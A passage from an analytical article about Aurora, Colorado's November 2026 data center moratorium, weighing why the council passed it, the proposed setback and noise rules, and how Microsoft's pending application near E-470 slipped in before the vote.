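The November vote came four weeks after the October rejection, with another failed attempt in between. An event after November 10 most easily explains the change.

The text may have changed. When Coffman canceled the special meeting in October, he said that without certain members' votes "an indefinite data center moratorium" was unlikely to pass, Harford reported. The November measure had an end date, and members worried about a lawsuit or about driving business away could accept a ten-month pause more easily than an indefinite one. This would be a strong explanation if the version that failed in early November was indefinite, but if that version also had an end date, adding one was not enough to win over the council.

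Public pressure was intense, but it had been for some time. Harford described residents shouting "shame" at council members when they rejected the moratorium in October, and the measure failed again two weeks later. A member who voted no despite the shouting was unlikely to give in merely because people stayed angry. Still, the pressure could have built up gradually, and members may have wanted to end a fight that was taking over their meetings. Coffman credited residents when he said they "prevailed," but a mayor would be expected to say that to a room full of voters after a long dispute.

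Vantage's departure fits the timing better. With Trident gone, members no longer had to worry that passing a moratorium would bring a lawsuit from Vantage or prevent the campus from moving away from Windler. They could also vote yes without seeming to punish a particular company. But the departure can't explain why a moratorium was on the agenda, because the vote was planned while Vantage was still saying it hadn't decided.

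The expected vote may also have influenced Vantage's withdrawal. If Vantage learned before the meeting that the moratorium had enough votes, it had a reason to settle its plans in Aurora while it could still get something for leaving. Public pressure probably led to both the repeated proposals and Vantage's withdrawal. The withdrawal and the end date then probably made it easier for the last member or two to vote yes. Only a small shift was needed, since Coffman and the August supporters already made a majority on paper.

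Some members already had reason to vote yes. In August, Amy Wiles had described the resolution containing the pause as "simply an ask to get things right" before the city went too far, according to Sentinel Colorado. The council more or less accepted that argument in November, after three months in which developers could keep filing.

### The permanent rules

The moratorium is meant to give the city time to write permanent rules. On November 25, The Denver Focal's *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans* (2026) said the city had not settled the details or announced a timeline. It said the council would likely consider where data centers could go, how developers would disclose and offset their use of energy and water, and what community benefits they should provide.

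The council had already banned evaporative cooling at future data centers in September, and in early December it was considering a specific minimum distance between data centers and homes.

| Subject | Earlier rules | New or proposed rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | City standards for large water users, which effectively ruled out heavy evaporation | Explicit ban on evaporative cooling at future data centers | Adopted in September |
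| Distance from homes | Limits based on the zoning of the data center's own land | No data center within 750 feet of residentially zoned land | Under consideration |
| Hearings | Required for conditional uses, which covered data centers in some mixed-use zones | Conditional use, with a hearing, from 750 feet out to half a mile | Under consideration |
| Noise | Same limits as for other businesses, varying by zone and time of day | Members discussed noise in August | No new limit known |

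The distance rule would be the biggest change. Along a mile of straight neighborhood edge, the 750-foot ban would cover about 91 acres, and the 1,890-foot-deep strip where a data center would need a hearing would cover another 229. Most of the affected land would therefore stay open to data centers, but a developer would have to persuade the planning commission that the project belonged there.

A data center would not be quiet from 750 feet away. A single chiller that measures 60 decibels at 100 meters would measure about 53 at 750 feet (229 meters) and about 42 at half a mile, and a whole campus would be louder. Neighbors just outside the 750-foot line would still depend heavily on the city's noise limits, and Aurora has no known plan to add a limit for low-frequency hum.

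The hearing could make up for some of this if the commission used it to ask for a noise model and set conditions on the equipment. At Windler, a hearing would have come before Vantage had permission to build, when residents could still have influenced the layout.

### Microsoft's application

Members of the residents' group Join Unite welcomed Vantage's departure. They soon learned that Microsoft had applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet near East 56th Avenue and E-470, The Denver Focal reported.

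The building would be somewhat smaller than either of Trident's two. At the power per square foot Vantage plans for Wisconsin, it would need about 150 megawatts, close to the full capacity of Aurora's largest existing data center. This estimate is rough because Microsoft would probably fill the building with its own computers, and its design could use quite a different amount of power.

City documents described by The Denver Focal give the order of events:

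- In October, Microsoft submitted its application. It also filed a subdivision plat, a map dividing land into lots, for property it already owned.
- On Friday, November 20, it revised the application.
- On Monday, November 23, the city's review period began, according to a city letter. The council passed the moratorium that evening.

Microsoft first filed its application weeks before the vote, but the review began only hours before it, which is when the Denver Focal's headline describes the application as slipping in. The planned vote had been public for two days when Microsoft revised its plans on November 20, so the company may have been responding to the expected moratorium, or it may have been answering routine comments from city staff. A company can't design a building of this size in two days, so the moratorium may have affected when Microsoft finished its paperwork but can't be why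 the company applied.

Microsoft's project is going ahead, most likely because Colorado law protects pending applications from later rules. If the October filing was complete enough to count, Microsoft applied weeks before the moratorium. The city might argue that only the revised version counted, but that still came three days before the vote. The margin would shrink to a few hours only if the moratorium used the start of the city's review as its cutoff, and Microsoft met that cutoff too.

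City staff had little discretion to delay the review. No moratorium was in force on Monday morning, and the council had turned one down in October. If staff had refused to start reviewing a complete application because of a vote scheduled for that evening, Microsoft would have had good reason to sue.

Whether an earlier moratorium would have stopped the project depends on which day in October Microsoft filed its application. If it filed before the council's vote on October 26, state law would probably have protected the application even if the moratorium had passed that night. If it filed afterward, the application was allowed because the vote failed. A moratorium in August would have been much more likely to block the application.

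Aurora could still gain several data centers, including Microsoft's, while its moratorium is in force. Projects that filed before November 23 are probably in much the same legal position as Microsoft's, though some of the five that were in the city's development process in June may have dropped out.

Neighbors asked for more information about Microsoft's plans. Dan Bergander of Join Unite wanted a "Reader's Digest version" of the site plan and asked whether the project was "just the first building of five buildings". If Microsoft's current application covers only one building, the company would normally need to file again for the next, and the moratorium would block that filing until the fall of 2027. If the application already covers later phases, state law may protect those as well. The subdivision plat, which shows how Microsoft wants to divide the land, could help neighbors work out which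 is the case.

Microsoft did not respond to The Denver Focal's request for comment. It is unclear whether Coffman or other council members have taken a position on the project. The existing code still allows the planning director to refer the site plan to the commission for a public hearing, which could give residents a better look at the project.
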